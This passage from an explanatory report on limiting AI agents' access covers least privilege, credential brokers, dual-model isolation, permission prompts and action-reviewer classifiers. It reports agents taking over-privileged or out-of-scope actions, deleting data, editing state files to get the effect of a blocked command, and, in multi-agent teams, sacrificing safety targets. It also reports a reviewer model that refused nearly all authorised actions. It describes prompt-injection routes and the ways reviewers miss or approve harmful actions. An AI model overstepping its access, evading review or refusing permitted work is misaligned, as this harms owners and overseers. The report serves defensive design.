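Stronger models did better in some cases but not all. The two small models were the worst in June, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were among the best in both tests. But Qwen3.5-397B, which is far larger than Qwen3-8B, still made over-privileged choices in more than a third of the October scenarios. In June, Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, made fewer such choices than Grok 4.1 Fast or DeepSeek-v3.2. As with cheating and prompt injection, a model's developer seems to matter as well as its capability.

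Llama-3.1-8B's low October rate is misleading because the model often called nonexistent tools after an error. Its June rate was more than four times as high, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the test setup.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was restrained partly because it gave up. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, often explaining that it had avoided the more powerful tools. It completed 19.9% of tasks without help and 32.0% with only the instruction, which told it to retry. An owner would probably prefer an unfinished job to an unnecessary use of administrator powers, but retrying the same tool would have finished the job without them.

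### How much useful work narrow access blocks

The usual objection to least privilege is that it stops agents from doing their jobs, and Shavit's figures give this some support. If a bakery gave its agent 20 tasks a week, and those tasks resembled the benchmark's, about eight would be flagged and six blocked under the full audit. Under the more lenient version, which checks tools and arguments and exempts reads of the user's own data, about five would be flagged and two blocked.

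Setting limits from the request alone makes some false denials unavoidable. In at least 15% of harmless tasks, the agent used a tool that the plan had left out. The same problem arises with Alice's email, where nobody could have known at the start that the agent would need Slack.

Other results are more encouraging. Progent left task completion roughly unchanged, probably in part because its policy can expand during a task and every expansion was approved in the test. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which also describes PAuth, reports that PAuth allowed every harmless task and blocked every malicious call in the paper's own tests, including one on the agent OpenClaw. Shavit's replay somewhat overstates how many tasks fail, because it counts a task as failed once the audit stops a call, whereas a live agent might find another permitted way to finish. It also overstates the protection, because an attacked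 agent might find another permitted way to do what the attacker wants.

The two AgentDojo studies reached different results on the simplest approach, in which a model picks the relevant tools and the system hides the rest. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed fewer tasks with this filter. Shavit, working from published logs, found that the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, while successful attacks fell to 6.5%. The studies started from different attack rates, 39.9% and 45.7%, so their sets of runs were not identical. If Shavit's figures hold more widely, hiding tools from the start may reduce task completion less than refusing calls later, because the agent plans around the tools it has.

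How much a false denial delays work also depends on whether someone is available to correct it. The bakery's owner can approve a missing tool in a few seconds during the day, but a denial at 2 a.m. can stall the job until morning. Shavit tried having a second model reconsider flagged calls. In one of the leaner versions, the share of harmless tasks with a flagged call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the second model let through none of 226 harmful calls.

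An occasional delay to a small refund may do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. The bakery could accept many false denials for a token that can delete a database. If the owner values a lost hour at $30 and the database at $50,000, the break-even point would be about 1,700 one-hour delays for each deletion prevented.

### What published guidance recommends

The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. The protocol also requires servers to treat a broad scope as including the narrower ones, so that an agent with enough access doesn't have to ask again.

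Starting with few permissions suits tasks whose needs become clear only during the work. But each request for more access adds a prompt, and users of coding agents already approve nearly all the prompts they see. If the protocol's advice leads to a prompt for every new tool, users may soon grant the broadest scope to make the prompts stop. Progent and MiniScope reduce the number of prompts because they prompt users only when the agent needs something beyond its current limits.

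Industry guidance cited in the elastic least privilege proposal recommends giving each agent its own identity and a specific scope, instead of letting it use a person's login. The agent then doesn't inherit all the access that the person has built up, and the service's records show which actions were the agent's.

The proposal takes its forbidden combination from another guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, under which one session should not combine untrusted content, sensitive data and the power to change things or send data out. The bakery's refund agent could easily break this rule, since it may read a customer's complaint, see payment records and send money. The owner could give the agent that issues the refund only the order number, without the complaint.

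## Separating the strongest model from the credentials

The model that works out what to do need not be the one that does it. A company can use its strongest model for the hardest thinking and keep production credentials out of that model's reach. Developers do this in three main ways, which they can also combine:

| Arrangement | Who reads the data | Who decides | Who acts | Who holds the credential |
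|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Strong model | Strong model | Strong model | The agent |
| Adviser | Both models | Cheaper model, with advice | Cheaper model | The cheaper model's agent |
| Reader | A model without tools reads untrusted text | Main model | Main model | The main agent |
| Broker | The agent | The agent proposes, and the broker's rules allow or refuse | Broker | Broker |

### One migration and four errors

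Suppose the dental software company stores a phone number with every appointment and wants to store it with the patient instead. Its migration, a change to the structure of a database, has three steps:

1. Add a phone column to the patients table.
2. Copy in the number from each patient's latest appointment. If that field is blank, look for a number in the note the clinic typed.
3. Delete the phone column from the appointments table.

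The table shows which errors each arrangement would stop if the company used it alone. The executor, which is the adviser's partner, has a login for only the two tables. The broker has a list of approved operations.

| Error | Adviser with a narrow executor | Reader | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the billing table to clear an error message | Yes | No | Yes |
| It deletes the email column instead of the phone column | Only if the adviser notices in time | No | Yes |
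| Hidden text in a note tells it to replace every patient's number | No, since the task includes writing numbers | Yes | No, if the list allows any number |
| The plan deletes numbers that exist nowhere else | No | No | No |

### A strong adviser and a cheaper executor

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* lets a cheaper model, the executor, call a stronger one, the adviser, during a task. The executor chooses when to make the call. Anthropic's servers then send the adviser the whole transcript, including tool results. The adviser has no tools, and only its written advice goes back to the executor. Claude Code's opusplan setting, described in Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, has Opus write the plan and Sonnet carry it out.

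In the migration, Opus could propose the three steps and Haiku could run them. If Haiku tried to delete the billing table, the database would reject the command because Haiku's login doesn't permit it. The same login would also stop Opus. The split adds a further protection because Opus, without tools, cannot search for a credential with wider access.

The quality results are mixed. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2% on a web research test with an Opus adviser and 19.7% alone. With an adviser, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a programming test and cost 11.9% less per task. But Anthropic turned off extended thinking only when Sonnet had an adviser, so the adviser may not explain the whole saving.

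*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) paired Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared two ways of deciding when to ask for advice. Either the system's own coordinating model decided, or a small trained controller did, using signs such as error messages and how far the task had got.

| Tasks completed | Cheap model alone | Coordinator chooses when to ask | Controller chooses when to ask | Strong model alone |
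|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 18.0% | 29.3% | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| Command-line work | 21.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 51.3% |
| Customer service | 72.5% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% |

With the controller, the pair closed 44–81% of the gap between the two models at 35–48% of the strong model's cost. The coordinator made only about one request every two tasks, mostly in the last third of the work. In the migration, a request that late could come after the column had been deleted.

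The executor may ignore even well-timed advice. On the programming tasks, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the failures that remained when the controller was used.

Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, found a related problem in a test with ten invented insurance claims. Haiku 4.5 alone got seven claims right in one run and four in another. With an Opus adviser, it got nine and seven. It was right on the claims it asked about and wrong on borderline ones it decided without asking. Sonnet 5 alone at medium effort got all ten right in both runs. It cost about 5 cents a claim, while Haiku with its adviser cost about 11 cents. Ten claims are too few for a precise comparison, but they show that a pair can cost more than a better single model and still do worse.

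Lehrburger suggests tying the consultation to a simple signal, such as the size of a payout, because the cheaper model lacks the judgement to recognise a hard case. For the migration, the signal could be any command that deletes something. Anthropic's API lets developers force some executors to consult, but the company's newest Opus, Sonnet and Fable models reject that option, and Claude Code has no such setting.

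Developers may also be unable to check what the adviser recommended. When the newest Opus model is the adviser, Anthropic returns the advice in encrypted form, which the executor can use but the developer can't read. Opus 4.8 returns plain text.

All these experiments measured how many tasks the agents completed or got right. They show how the split affects quality and cost, but not whether it prevents accidents, because none of them counted destructive actions.

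### A reader without tools

OpenClaw advises users to have a reader agent without tools summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed a similar but stricter split. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text, and a "privileged" model has the tools. The privileged model must never see free text that the quarantined model wrote, because a hidden instruction can survive in a summary.

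Ordinary software between the two models stores the text under a name such as $VAR1, and the privileged model works only with that name. Willison allows an exception for output that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

OpenClaw's summaries break this rule. They may filter out many hidden instructions, but an agent with tools still reads whatever gets through. ConductorOne, whose agents approve or deny access requests, also lets readers summarise what people type, but it has them put the summary into a fixed structure before an agent with powers uses it.

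In the migration, the reader could receive one note at a time and return either a phone number or "none". Software would reject anything else, so an instruction to replace every patient's number could not reach the main agent. A malicious note could still make the reader return a false number for that one patient. The reader could also make errors without any attack, such as returning a fax number.

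Separating the models does not by itself prevent leaks of private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked example in which the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email. A hidden instruction makes the model quote the user's private notes in the draft, and the plan then sends the draft as intended. The data leaks even though the privileged model never processes the attacker's text.

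#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this flaw in 2025 with their CaMeL system. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value, including those the quarantined model extracts, and checks the tags against security policies before each call. Because the interpreter makes the calls, neither model needs the credential.

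In the email example, the tags stop the notes from being sent, whatever the quarantined model writes. But the guarantee depends on what attackers can observe. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an attacker who sees the full details of refused calls can still learn about the notes, while one who sees only which tool was refused cannot. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL's developers had not proved that its tracking was sound, and describes leaks, including one that involves a part of the program that never runs.

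Christodorescu and colleagues point out that writing a plan as code also lets software analyse it before it runs, provided the tools' behaviour is clearly defined.

CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent. The planner writes its program before it receives any results, so it needs a description of what each tool will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information and that the researchers had to add it. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

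*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that two separated models cannot complete a task when the steps are in the untrusted data. One example is an email from Alice listing weekly tasks, and another would be a request to "follow the migration guide the supplier sent".

### A broker that holds the secret

A broker is software that adds the credential to an agent's requests and carries them out, as MiniScope does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved its hosted agents to this design. Code that Claude wrote used to run in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its environment to obtain them. Anthropic now keeps the tokens for outside tools in a vault. A proxy fetches the right token and makes the call, and the software that runs the agent never receives that token.

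Anthropic decided that narrowing the tokens' permissions was not enough, because that relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. It treated this growing capability as a reason to move credentials further from the model.

Some brokers give the agent a temporary credential instead of making the call themselves. An individual draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes short-lived, narrow credentials and separates the decision to grant access from the delivery of the credential, but it is not a standard. agentgateway (2026) objects that a temporary credential is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory, and prefers a gateway that adds the secret to each request. It makes such a gateway, but the speed of the PocketOS deletion supports its objection.

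Hiding a credential prevents the agent from copying it or using it elsewhere, but if the broker held an administrator key and passed on every command, the agent could still delete the billing table. The broker's rules protect against such mistakes. For the migration, they could permit exactly three operations, including deleting one named column, and the broker would then refuse to delete the email column.

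The rules also have to cover who is asking. Surapani and colleagues warn of the "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If the dental company's marketing agent could send requests to the same broker, it might be able to delete the phone column too.

### A wrong plan that every part carries out

Suppose the company combines all three arrangements. Its strongest model writes the plan, a reader extracts numbers from the notes, a cheaper model requests each step, and a broker checks the requests against the approved list.

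The plan assumes that each patient has one phone number, but for 900 appointments clinics had deliberately entered a different one, such as the number of the parent bringing a child. Step 2 copies only the number from each patient's latest appointment. The cheaper model then requests step 3, the broker finds it on the list, and the database deletes the column along with the other 900 numbers.

The reader and the executor made no mistakes, and no agent exceeded its permissions. A narrower login would not have helped, because the task included the deletion. A query for old numbers missing from the new column would have revealed the problem, but the planner would have included one only if it had treated its assumption as uncertain.

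In the adviser arrangement, the strong model might notice the differing numbers if the executor looked at a few families' appointments before asking for advice, because the adviser would then receive those rows. CaMeL's planner would have written its program before any data came back. Isolation that protects a planner from hidden instructions also keeps it from seeing evidence that its plan is wrong.

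### Lost context, delay and weaker models

Context can also be lost when one model condenses information for another. In a further test by Lehrburger, five Haiku agents gathered the facts of each claim and Sonnet decided it using a one-page summary of the insurer's manual. The system cost about 2 cents a claim and got nine of ten right in both runs. Both times, it wrongly rejected a claim because it considered the driver unauthorised. The Haiku agents had reported that the driver was the customer's son and lived at home, but the summary left out the exception that covered him.

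Consultation also takes time. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a trained adviser raised a finance agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%, while the average time per query rose from 214 to 257 seconds and the average cost from $0.93 to $1.14. Extra components also introduce faults. Willison called the dual-model proposal "pretty bad" because of its complexity, and warned that one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

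The adviser arrangement also gives the tools to the weaker model, which conflicts with OpenClaw's advice to run tools only with the best one. That advice is reasonable, since a weaker model may misread the plan or be easier to redirect. A company can follow it without giving the strongest model a broad credential by having that model work through a broker with a short list of approved operations.

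The main argument for a cheaper executor is therefore price, but *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that a stronger model at low effort can cost less than a weaker one at high effort. A cheaper executor makes most sense for routine steps where its access is too narrow for a mistake to do much damage.

Deleting a column from a production database is not such a step, but it may not need any executor model. Once the strong model has written the migration as database commands and someone has tested them on a copy of the data, ordinary software can run them exactly as written. Only the clinics' notes would still need a model, and that model could work without tools.

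## Having a person or another model review each action

A person or a separate model can still stop an agent with a broad credential by checking each action before it runs. The person answers a permission prompt, while the model, called an action reviewer, approves or blocks what the agent proposes. Neither kind of review narrows the agent's access, so the protection depends on the share of errors it catches, which is d in the formula for expected harm.

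### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in early 2026, according to Anthropic, and 97% by August. A rate that high doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. The model that reviews Codex's requests approves about 99%.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, which shows that they push back when they have something they can judge. The figure doesn't measure how much danger they caught, because people also reject plans for other reasons, such as preferring another approach.

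*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and identifies problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. Commands are harder to judge than plans, and in 31 of the 105 the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing "python3 setup.py" but not what the script would do.

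Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, approved destructive commands and configuration changes less casually.

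People can also feel sure of a check that missed the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks that could not have revealed it. The study tested the review of finished work, which gives people more time and more to look at than a permission prompt does.

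Approving actions is only one form of oversight. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also had the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode evaluate the same commands.

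| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also hard for people to catch.

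About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even among fresh testers about five in six missed the command. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start.

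Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read the prompt more carefully, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, which favors a reviewer that judges commands by their text. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions.

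At a conference, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the main risks under auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". If the average reviewer misses six out of seven dangerous commands, doing better than that reviewer is a low standard. The study provides little evidence of how auto mode compares with an attentive engineer who reviews two production changes a week.

### How Claude Code's action reviewer works

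In auto mode, an action goes through up to five steps, which Anthropic describes in its documentation and in its earlier article on the design:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. It runs an action that matches one of the user's allow-rules, refuses one that matches a deny-rule, and prompts the user if a rule requires a prompt.
2. It lets through actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder, with exceptions for some protected files.
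3. A fast filter examines nearly everything else. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it still objects, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

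The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes what Claude writes about its own actions, so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to approve them. It also removes tool results, because they may contain an attacker's text.

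Removing the results makes it harder for the classifier to catch the agent's honest mistakes. Suppose the bakery's owner says "delete the old test volume", and the agent lists the volumes and asks to delete number 7731. The classifier's input doesn't include the list, so it can't determine whether 7731 is the test volume or the one with the customers' orders. Anthropic accepts this limitation and compensates with cautious rules, such as its default rule against deleting stored resources that the user didn't name.

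The classifier also determines what the user has authorised. It starts from the user's request and treats everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. To lift a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. If the user tells Claude it may force-push, which means overwriting a project's shared history, the block stays in place unless the user also names the branch. Such an approval normally covers one action.

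If the user tells Claude Code "don't push", its classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the restriction as a rule, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long session and drops the message. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

### False alarms and misses

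A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless action that it blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. Anthropic measured both on the original version:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
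| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a tool that wrongly blocked one action in 12 would lead users to skip all checks again. With the reasoning step, a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

The 17% figure rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A reviewer might find such overreach harder to notice too.

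Even a low false positive rate produces many of the blocks that users see. At a rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but Gusto could see that figure even if its agents never tried anything dangerous.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

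In the earlier example of a better model with wide access, a reviewer that catches 83% of errors would cut expected harm from $9,000 a month to $1,700. Returning to the old, narrower access without a reviewer would cut it to $360, and doing both would cut it to $68.

### Codex's Auto-review

Auto-review judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of 720 such requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

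OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page for developers, explains how the reviewer decides. The two products made different choices about what to show it:

| | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, and most edits in the working folder | Whatever the sandbox already allows |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, project instructions, tool calls without results | A condensed transcript that includes tool results |
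| Can it look things up? | No, though Claude Code supplies some facts about unsaved work | Yes, with read-only checks |
| Repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in total: back to prompts | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews: Codex stops the turn |
| Overreach caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The catch rates in the last row come from different sets of cases, so they don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI had to invent its cases because its traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Invented cases may be more obvious than real ones, where the agent's action looks like ordinary problem-solving.

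If Auto-review denies an action, it tells Codex not to pursue the same result in another way. The user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can deny it again.

Auto-review doesn't cover actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could overwrite a week of unsaved work in the project folder without review. In the bakery example, whether the deletion is reviewed depends on the sandbox's network settings. With network access off, a request to the cloud host would cross the sandbox boundary and go to the reviewer. If the owner had added the host's address to the sandbox's allowed list so that the domain change could go ahead, the deletion would also have run without review.

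Claude Code has a similar gap for file edits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested its first version on 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. When the expected command for deleting old files was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state.

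Attackers can also mislead a reviewer into approving a harmful action, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this type of system to provide firm guarantees.

### Limits that the user never stated

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates than vendors report. Ji and colleagues measured 81%, compared with Anthropic's 17%. They attribute the gap to their tasks, which were deliberately ambiguous about which objects the agent was allowed to touch, and not to an error in Anthropic's figure.

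*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November run of newer versions on the same 128 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent asks to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

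The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code (a coding agent from the makers of the Qwen models) and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions. The researchers found no significant evidence that any of the three blocked out-of-scope actions more often than authorised ones.

This was partly the fault of the test. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating the limit, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions:

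| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the limit stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure differs from the 54% above because the classifier's verdicts varied between runs. It made between 10 and 16 mistakes on the same 24 actions.

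Stating the limit helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so a user who states a limit at the start may leave the reviewer little to catch. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so they knew exactly which limit would matter, while the bakery's owner would not have known to mention storage.

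Some mistakes remained even when the limit was stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. These approvals were mistakes because limited damage does not make an action authorised.

Other mistakes came from missing information about the target. Yang and colleagues asked nine models to judge requests to cancel a job by its number. When told the limit but shown no tool results, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, because they couldn't tell from a number whose job it was. They missed 4% when the tool results were included. This favours Codex's approach for honest errors like the bakery's wrong volume, while Anthropic's approach keeps an attacker's text away from the classifier. The test did not include attacks on the reviewer, so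 it doesn't show which approach is better overall.

A reviewer could also see what a command does before deciding whether to approve it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command in a sandbox, reports the effects to the reviewer, and keeps the result if the reviewer approves. This would help with a command like the one that emptied the personal website's database. However, a trial run is safe only if it cannot reach the real database, so the developer would have needed a copy of the database for the trial.

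### Whether reviewed sessions do less harm

The classifier also did better in the comparison of real sessions described earlier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic reports that manual sessions did worse at every level of severity tested.

Developers in the real sessions were doing their own work, which avoids the main weakness of the 1,053-person study, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode. In May and June, when auto mode was not yet the default, they may have kept manual approval for production systems, where errors do more damage, and used auto mode for safer work. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

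Examining only flagged sessions could also make the rates of serious harm differ between manual and auto mode when the true rates are the same. Suppose six of 1,000 manual sessions and six of 1,000 auto mode sessions involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

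The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the classifier prevents more harm, though it does count against the view that replacing people with a model greatly increased harm. Anthropic could measure the effect properly by assigning the mode at random and counting harmful actions across all sessions.

### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

Claude Code usually has one Claude model review another, and the reviewer is often the weaker of the two. For example, a user may run Fable or Opus while Sonnet 5 checks its actions. If both models misjudge an action in the same way, the review won't catch the error.

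A separate review can help even when the same model acts and reviews, because a model working on a task can apparently take a step that it would reject if it were only asked to judge it. *SEAM* (2026) compares what models do as agents with what they answer when asked whether to proceed with the same task. As the agent, GLM-5.3-Flash went ahead with 40% of the harmful tasks that it said to stop when asked. Across the five model settings tested, the figure ranged from 16% to 68%.

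This separation doesn't help if the model lacks the knowledge to see the mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. The rate depends on each model's own error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an agent and its reviewer each misjudge 20% of difficult cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4% of cases. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, both are wrong in 9.8%. Using a reviewer from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that figure to 8.2%. Using one from the same family that makes half as many errors lowers it from 9.8% to 6.3%, so a buyer would do better to look for an accurate reviewer than for one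 from another family.

In a study of 15 open models, pairing models from different families changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models judged fixed claims, such as which of two numbers is larger. Reviewing a command is a different task, and errors might be more strongly correlated when a model reviews something that a related model wrote.

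*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model and a GPT-5.4 session found about the same number of errors, but partly different ones. One review by each together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 came close enough to the mixed pair that the difference could be due to chance, so some of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

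A stronger reviewer is not always better in practice. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better in OpenAI's tests at recognising both risk and the user's intentions. When Yang and colleagues gave each product a stronger reviewer from the same company, the results were less encouraging:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, usual reviewer | Stronger reviewer |
|---|---|---|
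| Claude Code | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Codex | 77 of 84 | 82 of 84 |
| Qwen Code | 25 of 35 | 26 of 35 |

Even Claude Code's improvement is misleading, because Opus 5.5 refused every request in the reasoning step and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134, up from 23. The two sets of findings are compatible, because greater ability helps a reviewer use the evidence it has but doesn't supply rules that nobody wrote down.

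### Agents that review each other

Some companies run teams of agents and have them check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a team as safe as a single agent. In one task, a manager agent and eight programming agents, all running on the same Claude model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

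Teams generally behaved worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a model's capability did not predict how well its teams would behave.

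Reviewing the programmers' work did not reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had its own reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Reviewers were also told to consider the safety of the whole system. A shared group chat helped only in some cases.

The reason seems to be that each agent looked after its own part. Teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix a danger when they found one. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system.

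These experiments used only Claude models and measured how teams balance two goals, not how often they delete the wrong thing. But an action reviewer has a similarly narrow job. In the dental company's migration, the reviewer would see that the user had asked to delete the old phone column. It would therefore have good reason to approve the deletion, and the 900 numbers would still be lost.

Someone has to be responsible for checking that the migration loses no phone numbers. Srinivasan and colleagues let their safety lead change any file in the project, but doing the same here would add another agent with wide access. For the migration, the lead would only need to be able to read both tables and withhold approval for the last step.

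## Limiting and undoing the damage

The dental company's migration plan passed every check and still destroyed 900 phone numbers. Containment and recovery help in such cases because neither requires anyone to recognise the mistake beforehand. Containment limits what a wrong action can reach, which lowers s in the formula for expected harm, and recovery reverses some of the damage, which raises u.

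### How a sandbox enforces its limits

A program must go through the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, and a sandbox makes the operating system block more of these requests. OpenAI builds Codex's sandbox on tools that come with each operating system or can be installed on it, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. If the agent runs a script that tries to delete a folder outside the workspace, the operating system blocks the deletion, regardless of how the model assessed the folder.

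Users can add folders that Codex may change, or make particular files unreadable while keeping the surrounding files editable. A similar read restriction could have kept the PocketOS agent from its token, but only if someone had remembered which file held it.

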